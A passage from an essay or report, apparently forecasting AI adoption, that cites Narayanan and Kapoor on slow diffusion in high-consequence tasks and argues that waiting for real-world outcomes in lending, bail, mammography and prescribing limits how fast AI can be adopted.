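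Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated the objection in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that more general methods reduce the work of building each application, as in translation, but not for tasks where errors have serious consequences and simulation is difficult. Self-driving cars improved by driving more, but safety limited how much more they could drive at each stage, so a cycle that took a game-playing program hours took them over two decades. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that "slow diffusion will continue to be the norm in high-consequence tasks", however fast AI methods improve, though they give no probabilities. The forecasts here are similar for lending, bail and mammograms, but allow for faster adoption in prescribing, where outcomes for many drugs arrive within months and a state can widen permission step by step.

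Very capable AI could take over much of the work that has held other tools back, such as connecting a laboratory's computer to a clinic's, redesigning a ward's routine or preparing a claim for payment. But it could not shorten the wait to learn whether a borrower defaults within two years or whether a cancer was missed. If progress is as fast as the AI Futures Project expects, waiting for outcomes could be the bottleneck for more uses in 2031 than in 2026.
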